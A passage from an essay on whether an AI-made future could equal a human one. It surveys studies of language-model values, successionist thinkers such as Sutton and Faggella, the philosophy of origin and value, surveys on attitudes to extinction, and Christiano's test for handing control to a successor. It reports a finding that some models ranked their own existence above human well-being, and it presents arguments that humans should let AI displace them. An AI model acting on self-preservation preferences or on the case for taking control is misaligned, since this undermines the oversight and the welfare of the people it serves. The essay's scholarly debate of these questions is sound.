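Barnett's claim that AIs will have broadly human values can be partly tested, because today's language models have learned from human text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one, then repeated the question with the order reversed.

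Mazeika and colleagues first looked for cycles, in which a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* averages one unit more than *y* and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 92% of the time. Such functions fitted larger models' choices better, so the researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

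Some of these values were less reassuring than Barnett's argument suggests. In some tests, models put their own existence above human well-being. But training could change the results. When the researchers trained a model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations the training had not covered.

A later experiment casts doubt on how coherent these preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is fairly easy, so they tested whether the preferences carry over to new cases. Suppose, to invent an example, that a model given a choice between a pet parrot and a treatment that eases a disease picks the treatment. If it then picks the parrot over a complete cure, its preferences are inconsistent.

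The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Human reviewers and a second language model checked these seven-step "ladders", and 100 of the 146 passed. They then compared every step with a fixed set of 30 outcomes from neighbouring categories, 20 times each, which took about 420,000 questions per model. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passed only if it never went down. The table gives the share of curves that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

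| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but larger models did not consistently do better. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, a model could score 58.6% while getting each of the six upward steps right about 91% of the time. So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The models' preferences are mostly coherent but often inconsistent in the details.

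This makes current models a poor match for the optimiser in the paperclip example, which ranks every outcome by one fixed goal. Future models may not be, because reasoning made the models more consistent, and a model can be consistent whether its goal is good or bad. The second study also left out the earlier study's questions on power-seeking and self-preservation, which matter most for predicting what an AI would do with a galaxy.

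Neither study measures how human-like the models' values are overall. Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders that a language model had ranked in the intended order, so the agreement between the model's ranking and the intended order can't count as a finding. Both studies also record the choices models make between sentences when asked, and a system that controlled factories and probes might act on quite different preferences. A questionnaire also can't show whether such a system would experience anything when its preferences were satisfied.

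Training methods may change too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, expects future AIs to learn mainly from their own experience. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argued that this will make them much more powerful than AIs that learn from human data. If he is right, these AIs might have fewer human ideas about what matters, and Barnett's argument would lose much of its support.

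### Successionists

Barnett claims that an AI future might be no worse than a human one. Successionists go further and think that humanity should hand the future to AI, or that it would be acceptable to do so. Many of them believe that AIs would be better than us.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, held this view early on. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would develop a consciousness comparable with ours. The Futurist (1999) quoted him as calling machines that grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values "children of our minds". According to Elon University's record of a 1995 interview, he said that robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. He thought robots would be more likely than our biological children to bring us back to life.

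Moravec is close to the people who want to align AI, because he requires that the machines share our goals. If humans would endorse such successors on reflection, the future those successors make is human-made as defined here.

Sutton asks for less. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He described the change as the start of an age of design. Humans can make children without understanding how a mind works, but designers who understand their AIs can improve them deliberately, and those AIs can then design others. He ranks this with the formation of stars, planets and life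 among the great stages of the universe, and thinks we should be proud of it.

Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, and he accepts that it could go well or badly. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too. If we would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis, calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle whether to trust them. Patel suggested giving AIs values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values, but agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

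That condition fits awkwardly with some of his other statements, because a handover can't be voluntary for people who have no right to refuse it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical.

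Dan Faggella, a market researcher who studies the AI industry, calls the AI he hopes for a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had already used in a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have better experiences than we can imagine.

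Not all the guests agreed with him. Some hoped to enhance humans or merge them with machines, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool. So the list of employers is weak evidence of what staff at those companies believe. But one researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would not mind if humans died out, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

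### What would make a successor good enough

Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, asks scientists and philosophers what kinds of mind would deserve to steer the future. The cosmologist Martin Rees gave consciousness as a condition in his interview with Faggella, titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Scott Alexander, who is willing to accept some AI successors, gives a longer list of conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*.

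Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared forever. If we are lucky, any information processing clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious, but consciousness may belong to only a few kinds of mind. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to a single mind. Millions of copies of today's models run at once, but a society of them might be more like a hive than a nation. He would also want art, science, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, but music seems to be a side effect of how human brains work, and intense optimisation might remove it.

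He doesn't think merging with AI would avoid these questions. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant some of them. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period in which human-AI hybrids would outperform AI alone to have ended before anyone can build them.

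| Who | What the successor should be like | How it should take over |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | It grows from humans and shares their goals and values | As children succeed their parents |
| Sutton | It is highly intelligent and can design other minds | Voluntarily |
| Faggella | It is conscious and can create far more value than humans | Humans let it |
| Rees | It is conscious | Humans step aside |
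| Alexander | It is conscious, consists of many individuals, and has art, science, philosophy and curiosity | Without force |

A strict total utilitarian would need only part of Alexander's list. A hedonist, for instance, would value a hive mind's pleasure as much as the same amount spread over a billion individuals, and would value art only for the pleasure it gave. Alexander's condition about force isn't about what the future contains. He also thinks the kind of AI he could accept won't appear by default, so creating a good successor would take much the same work as aligning AI.

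Faggella's argument shows that adding up welfare can favour handing the universe to AIs that are probably not conscious. Suppose an AI future would be worth 1,000 times as much as a human one if the AIs were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Handing over the universe would then have the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious exceeded one in 1,000. But this comparison assumes that humans would never create such minds themselves. As in Wei Dai's case for keeping control, humans could wait until they understood consciousness better, then create as many blissful digital minds as they chose. To justify handing over now, successionists would have to show that humans would refuse to create these minds, or that waiting would be worse than risking a universe filled with machines that feel nothing.

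*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's appeal as a way to relieve psychological strain. People who build AI while fearing that it might kill everyone can take comfort in a theory that makes them the heroes of cosmic history. This may be true of some of them, but it isn't evidence against the view, just as fear of death isn't evidence against the belief that humans should survive.

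Many successionists also appeal to the machines' connection to humans, which an impartial argument should exclude. Moravec calls the machines our children, Sutton asks us to see them as offspring, and the AI company researcher was comforted that they had learned from human writing. If only a future's contents mattered, an identical civilisation of machines built by aliens would be just as worthy of replacing us.

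## The view that human origin itself adds value

Successionists who appeal to kinship care about origins, and so do some philosophers, who argue that a thing's history can add to its value. Their examples are mostly pens, sculptures and landscapes, but if the same is true of civilisations, a human-made future could be better than an optimiser-made one with the same contents.

### Two identical universes

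In one imagined universe, people spend centuries deciding what the future should contain, and then build it. In a second, an optimiser kills everyone and pursues its own goal, which by luck leads to the same result. From the year 3000 onwards, the two universes are physically identical, so if the first still has humans, the second has exact copies of them, assembled by the optimiser. Is anything that happens after 3000 worth less in the second universe?

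The comparison covers only what happens after 3000 because the second universe's past includes billions of murders, and nearly everyone would call its whole history worse for that reason. A total utilitarian would rate the two futures after that date as equally good, since they contain the same lives. Someone who thinks that human origin adds value has to rank the first future higher even with the murders left out.

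Beliefs about the past complicate the test. Suppose that children in both universes learn at school that their ancestors chose the world they live in. The lesson is true in the first universe and false in the second. If contact with reality is part of a good life, as Yudkowsky thinks, people in the second universe have slightly worse lives, even though their brains are in the same states as those in the first. But history makes their lives worse only by making a belief false. To test origin alone, we have to suppose that nobody in either universe has any belief about who chose it.

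### Intrinsic value and final value

The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so exact copies must have the same amount of it. On that definition, a human-made future and an exact copy made by an optimiser have equal intrinsic value. But in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), Christine Korsgaard pointed out that philosophers were using one word for two contrasts, one between value a thing has in itself and value it gets from elsewhere, and the other between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it as a means. Someone might long for a mink coat for its own sake, much as they long to travel, but the coat's value as an end still depends on facts outside the coat, since nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold.

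Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, whatever that value depends on. In "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998), Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Suppose a thief steals the pen from a museum, leaves an identical one in its place, and nobody ever finds out. Visitors learn and feel the same things they would have from the original. Anyone who thinks the museum has still lost something is giving the original pen final value because of its history.

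Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000) argue that a dress can be valuable for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana. A critic might reply that the value lies in the fact that Diana owned the dress, not in the dress itself. They answer that the value of the fact depends on the value of the dress, since the fact seems worth caring about only if the dress is. This dispute makes little difference to the comparison of the two universes, because both accounts allow the existence of one thing to be worth more than the existence of another that looks exactly like it.

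These examples make it hard to deny that history can matter, but they don't show that human choice is the kind of history that adds value. Many people would refuse to wear a murderer's jumper even after it had been washed, and most of them would admit there is nothing wrong with the jumper. A sceptic can explain Diana's dress in the same way, as an object that stirs up feelings about somebody else. Defenders of human origin therefore need to say what is good about a future that people chose.

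Defenders of this view might appeal to achievement, since the people in the first universe carried out a plan and the optimiser reached the same outcome by luck. But an achievement seems to improve the lives of those who achieved it, and they lived before 3000. Defenders might also appeal to self-government, the good of living in a world of one's own choosing. But the later inhabitants of the first universe didn't choose their world either, since their ancestors chose it for them.

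Some critics would say this view commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its source. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a dream about a snake, but that is no reason to doubt the structure. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to value a civilisation less because an optimiser made it.

The truth of a claim about benzene doesn't depend on who thought of it, but many other facts do depend on the past, such as who owns a house or who owes money to whom. The two sides disagree about whether value is more like truth or more like ownership, so naming the fallacy doesn't settle the dispute.

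### Copies and replacements

In "Faking Nature" (1982), the environmental philosopher Robert Elliot considered a mining company that digs up a landscape and promises to restore it. He argued that even if the company did this perfectly, with every plant and sand dune back in its place, the result would be worth less than the original because its natural history would have a break in it. He imagined a council engineer who wants to lay pipes under a fragile sculpture and offers to replace it with an exact replica, which the owner would have good reason to refuse.

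His argument is hard to apply to the long-run future. Elliot thinks the restored landscape is worth less because humans designed it, so his argument hardly supports the view that human design adds value in general. His point about continuity might still apply. The first universe grew out of human history without a break, while in the second an optimiser wiped out a civilisation and happened to produce a copy of what it would have become.

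Another of Elliot's examples is closer to the optimiser's case. Someone receives a beautiful carving, treasures it, and then learns that the carver killed a person to get the bone. Most people would stop treasuring it. But this reasoning applies only partly to a civilisation of conscious beings, because a child matters just as much if its conception was a crime. So a bad origin can't make the welfare of anyone in the second universe count for less. If it lowers the value of that universe, it probably does so by lowering the value of its art, its institutions or the civilisation as a whole.

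In "Rescuing Conservatism", published posthumously in 2011, G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards valuable things that already exist. He thought it would be wrong to destroy a good painting to replace it with a slightly better one. Someone who would make the swap cares about the amount of value in the world and treats paintings as containers for it, whereas Cohen wanted people to care about the paintings themselves. He also wrote about personal attachments, such as his own to an eraser he had used for decades and would not have traded for a better one.

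People are valuable things that already exist, so Cohen's argument applies directly to successionism. It gives a reason not to replace humanity with something somewhat better, even if humans are not the best possible beings. But this reason applies before the replacement. By the year 3000 the optimiser has already destroyed what Cohen wanted to conserve, and his bias then favours conserving whatever valuable things exist in the second universe, including its machines. He also accepted that other considerations could outweigh the bias.

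### How much weight origin could carry

If human origin adds value to a future, it more plausibly adds a proportion of what the future's contents are worth than a fixed amount. Suppose the contents are worth *C*. Adding a fixed amount *b* makes a human-made future worth *C* + *b*, so even a universe of paperclips would be worth something if humans had chosen it, which seems wrong. Adding a proportion *p* makes the future worth *C* × (1 + *p*), so a barren universe stays at zero whoever chose it. A hellish universe, where *C* is negative, becomes worse if people chose it, and many would agree that deliberate cruelty is worse than an accident that causes the same suffering.

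If the two futures have identical contents, any positive *p* makes the human-made one better. If an AI civilisation's contents were worth 20% more than a human one's, *p* would have to exceed 0.2 for the human-made future to be better, and if they were worth 1,000 times as much, *p* would have to exceed 999. A connection with Lincoln might easily multiply a pen's value to a museum by that much, but few people would say that human choice multiplies the value of a trillion good lives by that much. Human origin therefore works well as a tie-breaker, but it is a much weaker reply to someone like Faggella, who expects machines to create vastly more value than humans could.

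Barnett's case against long delays to AI is also an objection to this view, because valuing the species for its own sake could mean letting billions of living people die to make extinction slightly less likely. This is a good argument against giving the species unlimited weight, but it doesn't show that the species has no final value. Someone can value Venice for its own sake and still refuse to let thousands of people die to keep it above water. Barnett's objection doesn't apply to the case of the two universes, because preferring the human-made one requires no sacrifice from anyone.

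### Taking humanity's side

The accusation Page made against Musk, that he was a "specieist", has a long history in the debate about animals. Peter Singer, who popularised the term speciesism in *Animal Liberation* (1975), used it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species. If humans matter more because they can reason, then newborn babies matter less than some animals. Critics also ask how valuing humans more simply because they are human differs from favouring people who share one's skin colour. The same challenge applies to anyone who prefers humans to machines with equally rich minds.

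Bernard Williams answered the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He observed that racists have rarely treated "he's white" as a sufficient reason, and have backed it up with claims about intelligence or character, most of them false. By contrast, people give and accept "she's a human being" as a reason without further justification. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could turn out to be unimportant, since it is humans who do the valuing, and they do it from within a human life.

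Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth, study humans carefully, and conclude that the world would be better without them. He thought that a human who accepted this conclusion and helped the aliens would have missed the point, because the question at that stage is which side you are on.

This case is more demanding than the hostile fleet in *Should The Future Be Human?* because the aliens here have good motives and may even be right about the world. An alien philosopher could use the same speech to appeal to other aliens' loyalty, and they would have just as much reason to stand by their own kind. The two speeches can't both show that the speaker's side would make the more valuable future. People have also asked which side someone is on in a great many unjust wars, so the question can be used to defend a bad cause.

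Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) makes a more personal case. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She opposes handing the future to AI because she has the same kind of preference for humanity. She could understand someone who thought human extinction was inevitable and was glad that AIs would at least survive, but she rejects the demand that people should choose extinction and be happy about it.

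Panickssery says biology hardwired this preference in her. That explains the preference but doesn't justify it, since biology also gave humans an urge to hurt their enemies, which most people try to control. But the family comparison doesn't depend on where the preference came from. Few people think a father has to prove his children are better than other children before he may refuse to swap them for others. Panickssery also accepts that it would be odd for her to expect other people to prefer her family to their own.

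A parent's love gives the parent a reason to favour their children, but it does not change the children's impartial value. That reason also has limits. A father may spend his money on his own daughter, but he may not steal another child's medicine for her. If the comparison holds, humans may refuse to make way for AIs and may keep enough of the universe for themselves and their descendants, but it is doubtful that they may prevent any other conscious beings from ever having a share.

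People can also value humanity without favouring their own species. *The ethics of species extinctions*, a review of work in environmental philosophy, treats the loss of a species' value as one possible reason extinctions caused by humans are bad, separate from the harm to individual animals. Someone who would regret the end of tigers, even if a more impressive cat replaced them, can regret the end of humans on the same principle. By that principle, though, a new species of conscious machine might also have this kind of value.

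### Projects that depend on successors

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) starts from what people want now and considers two cases. In the first, you know that you will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler thinks most people would be devastated in both cases, and that much of what they do would come to seem pointless. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that might take 50 years would have little reason to continue. He thinks even reading, music and friendship might lose some of their hold.

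He concludes that people depend on strangers who don't yet exist, in some ways more than on their own survival. Everyone alive today will die, and people mostly accept that, but they would find it harder to accept that nobody was coming after them. Part of his explanation is that valuing something includes wanting it to last.

AI successors clearly could not take the place of human ones for some projects, such as cancer research, since machines don't get cancer. A mathematical proof or a history of Rome might be as useful to them as to people. Songs and jokes are somewhere in between, depending largely on whether the machines had any taste for them. Scheffler's argument therefore supports successors who take up human projects, and gives no special weight to a future made by humans if nobody in it cares about anything people were doing. The argument also rests on the interests and attachments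 of people alive now, so once they are dead, it provides no further reason to rank one of the identical universes above the other.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or cuts lives short. People who hold further-loss views think it is also bad because there would be no more people afterwards, and so no more happiness, art or science. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be an improvement, though most condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

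On an equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, the identical universes differ in value only because of the murders, and they don't differ at all after 3000. Further-loss views leave more room for disagreement. The optimiser's civilisation makes up for a loss of happiness or scientific knowledge, but it makes up for the loss of humans in particular only if the optimiser has assembled some.

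Torres describes a case of extinction without killing, in which a superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. Someone who holds an equivalence view need not object. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have objected strongly, since he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". People who feel horror at an AI takeover can use the case to find out why. If most of the horror goes away when the last generation dies peacefully and by choice, it was a reaction to murder and had little to do with human origin.

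The case doesn't completely isolate going extinct. The last generation might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not, because they can't take comfort in the thought that life will go on. Torres counts that suffering as part of going extinct. Scheffler's work suggests that it could be severe even if nobody used force.

### Whether an AI could be one of us

Anyone who prefers humanity must also say who belongs to it. Bostrom has defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which, read literally, includes a paperclip maximiser. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli approaches the problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* by asking what kind of thing each of us is.

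According to animalism, each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. On this view, a machine with no biological parts could never be one of us, and if such machines replaced all humans, we would be extinct. Sauchelli objects that animalism also counts some happier outcomes as extinction. Suppose the environment deteriorates and people gradually replace everything except their brains with machinery. They keep their memories and friends, and might later change back. An animalist would probably have to conclude that nobody had survived, because the original organisms no longer exist, but many people who worry about extinction would disagree.

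They might prefer a psychological approach, on which each of us is a mind. A mind might continue to exist because of its memories, plans, character, consciousness or some mixture of these. If consciousness requires living tissue, ordinary AIs are still excluded. If it depends only on how a system processes information, an AI with the right kind of mental life might count as one of us. In that case, Sauchelli thinks we wouldn't automatically be extinct if only such AIs remained, although it would still be a catastrophe if they had killed everyone else. He doubts that current AIs qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital systems could have the kind of consciousness humans have.

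Under the psychological approach, the two universes differ in who survives. Suppose that people in the first universe had uploaded their minds before 3000. Many philosophers think that a mind survives only if its earlier states cause its later ones in the right way. If so, the uploads in the first universe are the same people who once lived on Earth. Their exact duplicates in the second universe are new people who seem to remember lives they never had, and the originals are dead. The people who lived before 3000 would have good reason to care which universe they were in. But this is a reason to value survival, and it would apply equally to a conscious AI that wanted to go on living.

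Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has proposed a narrower definition, on which humanity means human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She includes bodies because people may care that the beings who carry on have human bodies. Sauchelli replies that this needs a stronger motive, because the fact that some people care about bodies may not be enough to guide large decisions about the future. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), by contrast, Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. They also consider creating a successor that could pass on this value if humanity were about to die out. A machine could in principle have all three properties, so their argument applies to beings of any origin that have them.

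### How people judge human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to test whether people regard extinction as uniquely bad. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was bigger. People who think mainly about the victims should choose the gap between no deaths and 80%, while those who think mainly about the lost future should choose the gap between 80% and 100%.

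The researchers gave other groups different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they told them that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share of participants who found the last gap bigger, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

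| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. Most of the pattern held in the American repeat, but the effect of sterilisation there was too small to rule out chance. The expected ranking was also less common among the Oxford students who got the basic question. About a third of them ordered the outcomes differently, so the 37% describes only the rest.

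Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to forget the future unless reminded of it. The zebra result fits this, since people probably feel less for individual zebras and so have more attention left for the species. The results also suggest that people care a lot about what the future would contain. In the first survey, participants who expected a better future thought extinction was worse (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51). That fits a view based on the future's contents better than one on which human survival matters whatever the future is like.

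Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated the simpler question in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They found that 69% and 66% of two American samples, and 70% of a Chinese one, thought it would be bad if humans went extinct within about a century. Between 6% and 9% thought it would be good. The shares who thought it would be bad are lower than the 78% in the 2019 study, possibly because participants could now answer "neither good nor bad". On average, people considered even painless extinction bad, which is evidence that many of them don't hold an equivalence view. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

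Few of them would make whatever sacrifice it took to prevent extinction. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Most people therefore seem to give the survival of the species the limited kind of weight that Barnett's objection does not rule out. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of gaps, so the evidence that people don't find extinction uniquely bad still comes from the 2019 samples.

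Survey answers can't establish that human origin has value, just as a survey in 1700 couldn't have established that slavery was acceptable. They are better evidence of what people want, and so of what a human-made future might contain. But a short reminder doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so first answers are a poor guide to what people would think after long reflection.

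Neither study tests human origin directly. In the 2019 experiment, nobody replaced the humans in the extinction outcome, so participants who regretted the loss of humanity and those who regretted the loss of all future happiness would have given the same answer. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would need to add an outcome in which humans die out peacefully and equally happy machines replace them.

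## The view that no single goal should fill the universe

A total utilitarian with enough power might treat the universe much as a paperclip maximiser would, as Carlsmith pointed out in *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser). If only pleasure counts, the best use of any matter is to turn it into hedonium, a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of matter and energy. Human bodies aren't hedonium, so a strict utilitarian would have a reason to convert them. Carlsmith argues that a richer ideal than pleasure wouldn't remove the problem, because living people are unlikely to match whatever pattern turns out to be best.

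He still prefers joy and beauty to paperclips, but he objects that a contest over what to fill the galaxies with leaves out how agents who want different things should treat each other.

### Tolerance between agents with different goals

Carlsmith calls his alternative "niceness". A nice agent gives some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. His example comes from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens. The aliens practise something like factory farming, and Fridman could escape and remake their world. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman wouldn't just slaughter the aliens as he escaped.

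This example also shows why Carlsmith thinks niceness is more than a bargain. A bargain gives you a reason to hold back only while the other side can help or harm you. The aliens can do neither, but their wish to stay alive is still a reason not to kill them. He thinks niceness probably spread because it helped people cooperate, but that people now value it for its own sake.

He relies on boundaries like those in liberal societies, where people may do much as they please with their own property. He doesn't go as far as preference utilitarians, who would have to count even a sadist's wishes. Suppose some people who obey the law and treat their neighbours kindly love paperclips and fill their garages with them. A utilitarian might regret the waste, but a liberal would leave them alone, as she would a stamp collector. She would step in if they tortured someone in the garage, because that violates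 the victim's boundaries.

Suppose the paperclip lovers are so productive that they honestly acquire most of the world's wealth, and eventually most of the galaxies, while everyone else keeps a secure and very large home. Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded, because distant galaxies don't belong to humans yet. That would justify competing hard with the paperclip lovers, but not attacking them.

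Carlsmith would extend the same tolerance to AIs. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the makers of a superintelligence should have it carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Carlsmith argues that if the world already contained many AIs that were moral patients, they should plausibly have a say too. He thinks it would be speciesist to exclude them for not being human. Nor does he think different values would justify excluding them, because, as he told Wei Dai, the programmers could exclude most humans on the same grounds.

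He is even open to tolerating AIs that feel nothing, because he doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough to matter so much morally. Aliens might find that human brains lack some feature they consider essential, and we wouldn't want them to conclude that they could treat us however they liked. But without consciousness as a test, he needs another way to explain why a thermostat has no rights, and he admits he has only a rough idea of one.

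Tolerance is also hard to combine with safety. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if developers create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. For example, developers might make an AI safer by retraining it until it wants what they want, but this would not respect its wishes.

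### Handing over to a civilisation that would do the same

Paul Christiano, who compared AIs to companies, nevertheless argued in 2018 that some unaligned AIs would be acceptable heirs. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His main example is a deliberately implausible plan:

1. People simulate an Earth-like planet and let life evolve on it, restarting if necessary, until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
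2. They test whether that civilisation would itself hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction.
3. If it would, they show it the real world and put it in charge.

The new rulers would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than humans, so the AIs they built wouldn't outpace them so easily.

If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, and civilisations like it would receive worlds elsewhere. The test prevents selfish civilisations from taking advantage. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, half cooperative and half selfish, and that simulated ones are split the same way. The selfish ones always build their own AI and face a 10% risk of extinction. If handing over is safe, the results depend on what the cooperative ones do.

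| What the 50 cooperative civilisations do | Worlds run by cooperative civilisations | Worlds run by selfish ones | Worlds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build their own AI | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Hand over to any simulated civilisation | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to those that pass the test | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Handing over our world without testing whether the recipients would have done the same in our place would mostly help selfish civilisations. With the test, cooperative civilisations as a group end up with more worlds than if each had kept its own. The new rulers needn't share our tastes or try to do what we want, as long as they pass the test. Christiano sees this as an application of the golden rule. He also gives a selfish reason to hand over our world, since we may be in a simulation ourselves, with somebody outside checking whether we would.

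Readers doubted that anyone could run the test. An advanced civilisation would soon do much of its thinking with AIs and simulations, and simulating all of this exactly would take more computing power than the civilisation itself used, so the testers would have to predict its behaviour from a partial simulation. One reader thought this might be as hard as aligning an AI, because we know so little about how alien societies would develop. One answer was that testers who could rerun evolution could also watch the aliens under many different conditions, and even recruit some to explain the others. But aliens who guessed they were in a simulation might pretend to be cooperative.

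Another reader objected that such a successor would be aligned, since we would trust it only because we expected its values to be roughly like ours. The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is *trying* to do what its operators want, even if it buys them apples when they would have preferred oranges. The simulated civilisation isn't trying to do what we want, so by his definition it is unaligned even if its values resemble ours.

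The objection is stronger if we approve of the successor only because we expect to like what it builds. But reciprocity gives a separate reason to hand over, because if civilisations generally did so, ones like ours could receive worlds elsewhere, even if we disliked what our own successor did here. This reason depends on the assumption that distant civilisations reason as we do, which nobody can check. Someone who values the aliens' wishes for their own sake, and then adds the argument from reciprocity, may also be counting one intuition twice.

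Like Wei Dai, Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI and keep the option of handing over control later. He guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms might recover about 25% of the value lost by building them, but said that more thought could change his estimate to zero or to above 90%.

### Dividing the galaxies

Agents who want different things can often do better by sharing than by fighting. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want something like a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority got the Milky Way and the utilitarians got every other galaxy within reach, both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

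Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. The local group needs only one and gains nothing from more, while the expansive group values every galaxy equally. The table shows what share of its best possible outcome each group gets.

| Arrangement | Local group | Expansive group |
|---|---|---|
| Local group takes everything | 100% | 0% |
| Expansive group takes everything | 0% | 100% |
| Winner-takes-all fight with even odds | 50% on average | 50% on average |
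| 500 galaxies each | 100% | 50% |
| One for the local group, 999 for the expansive group | 100% | 99.9% |

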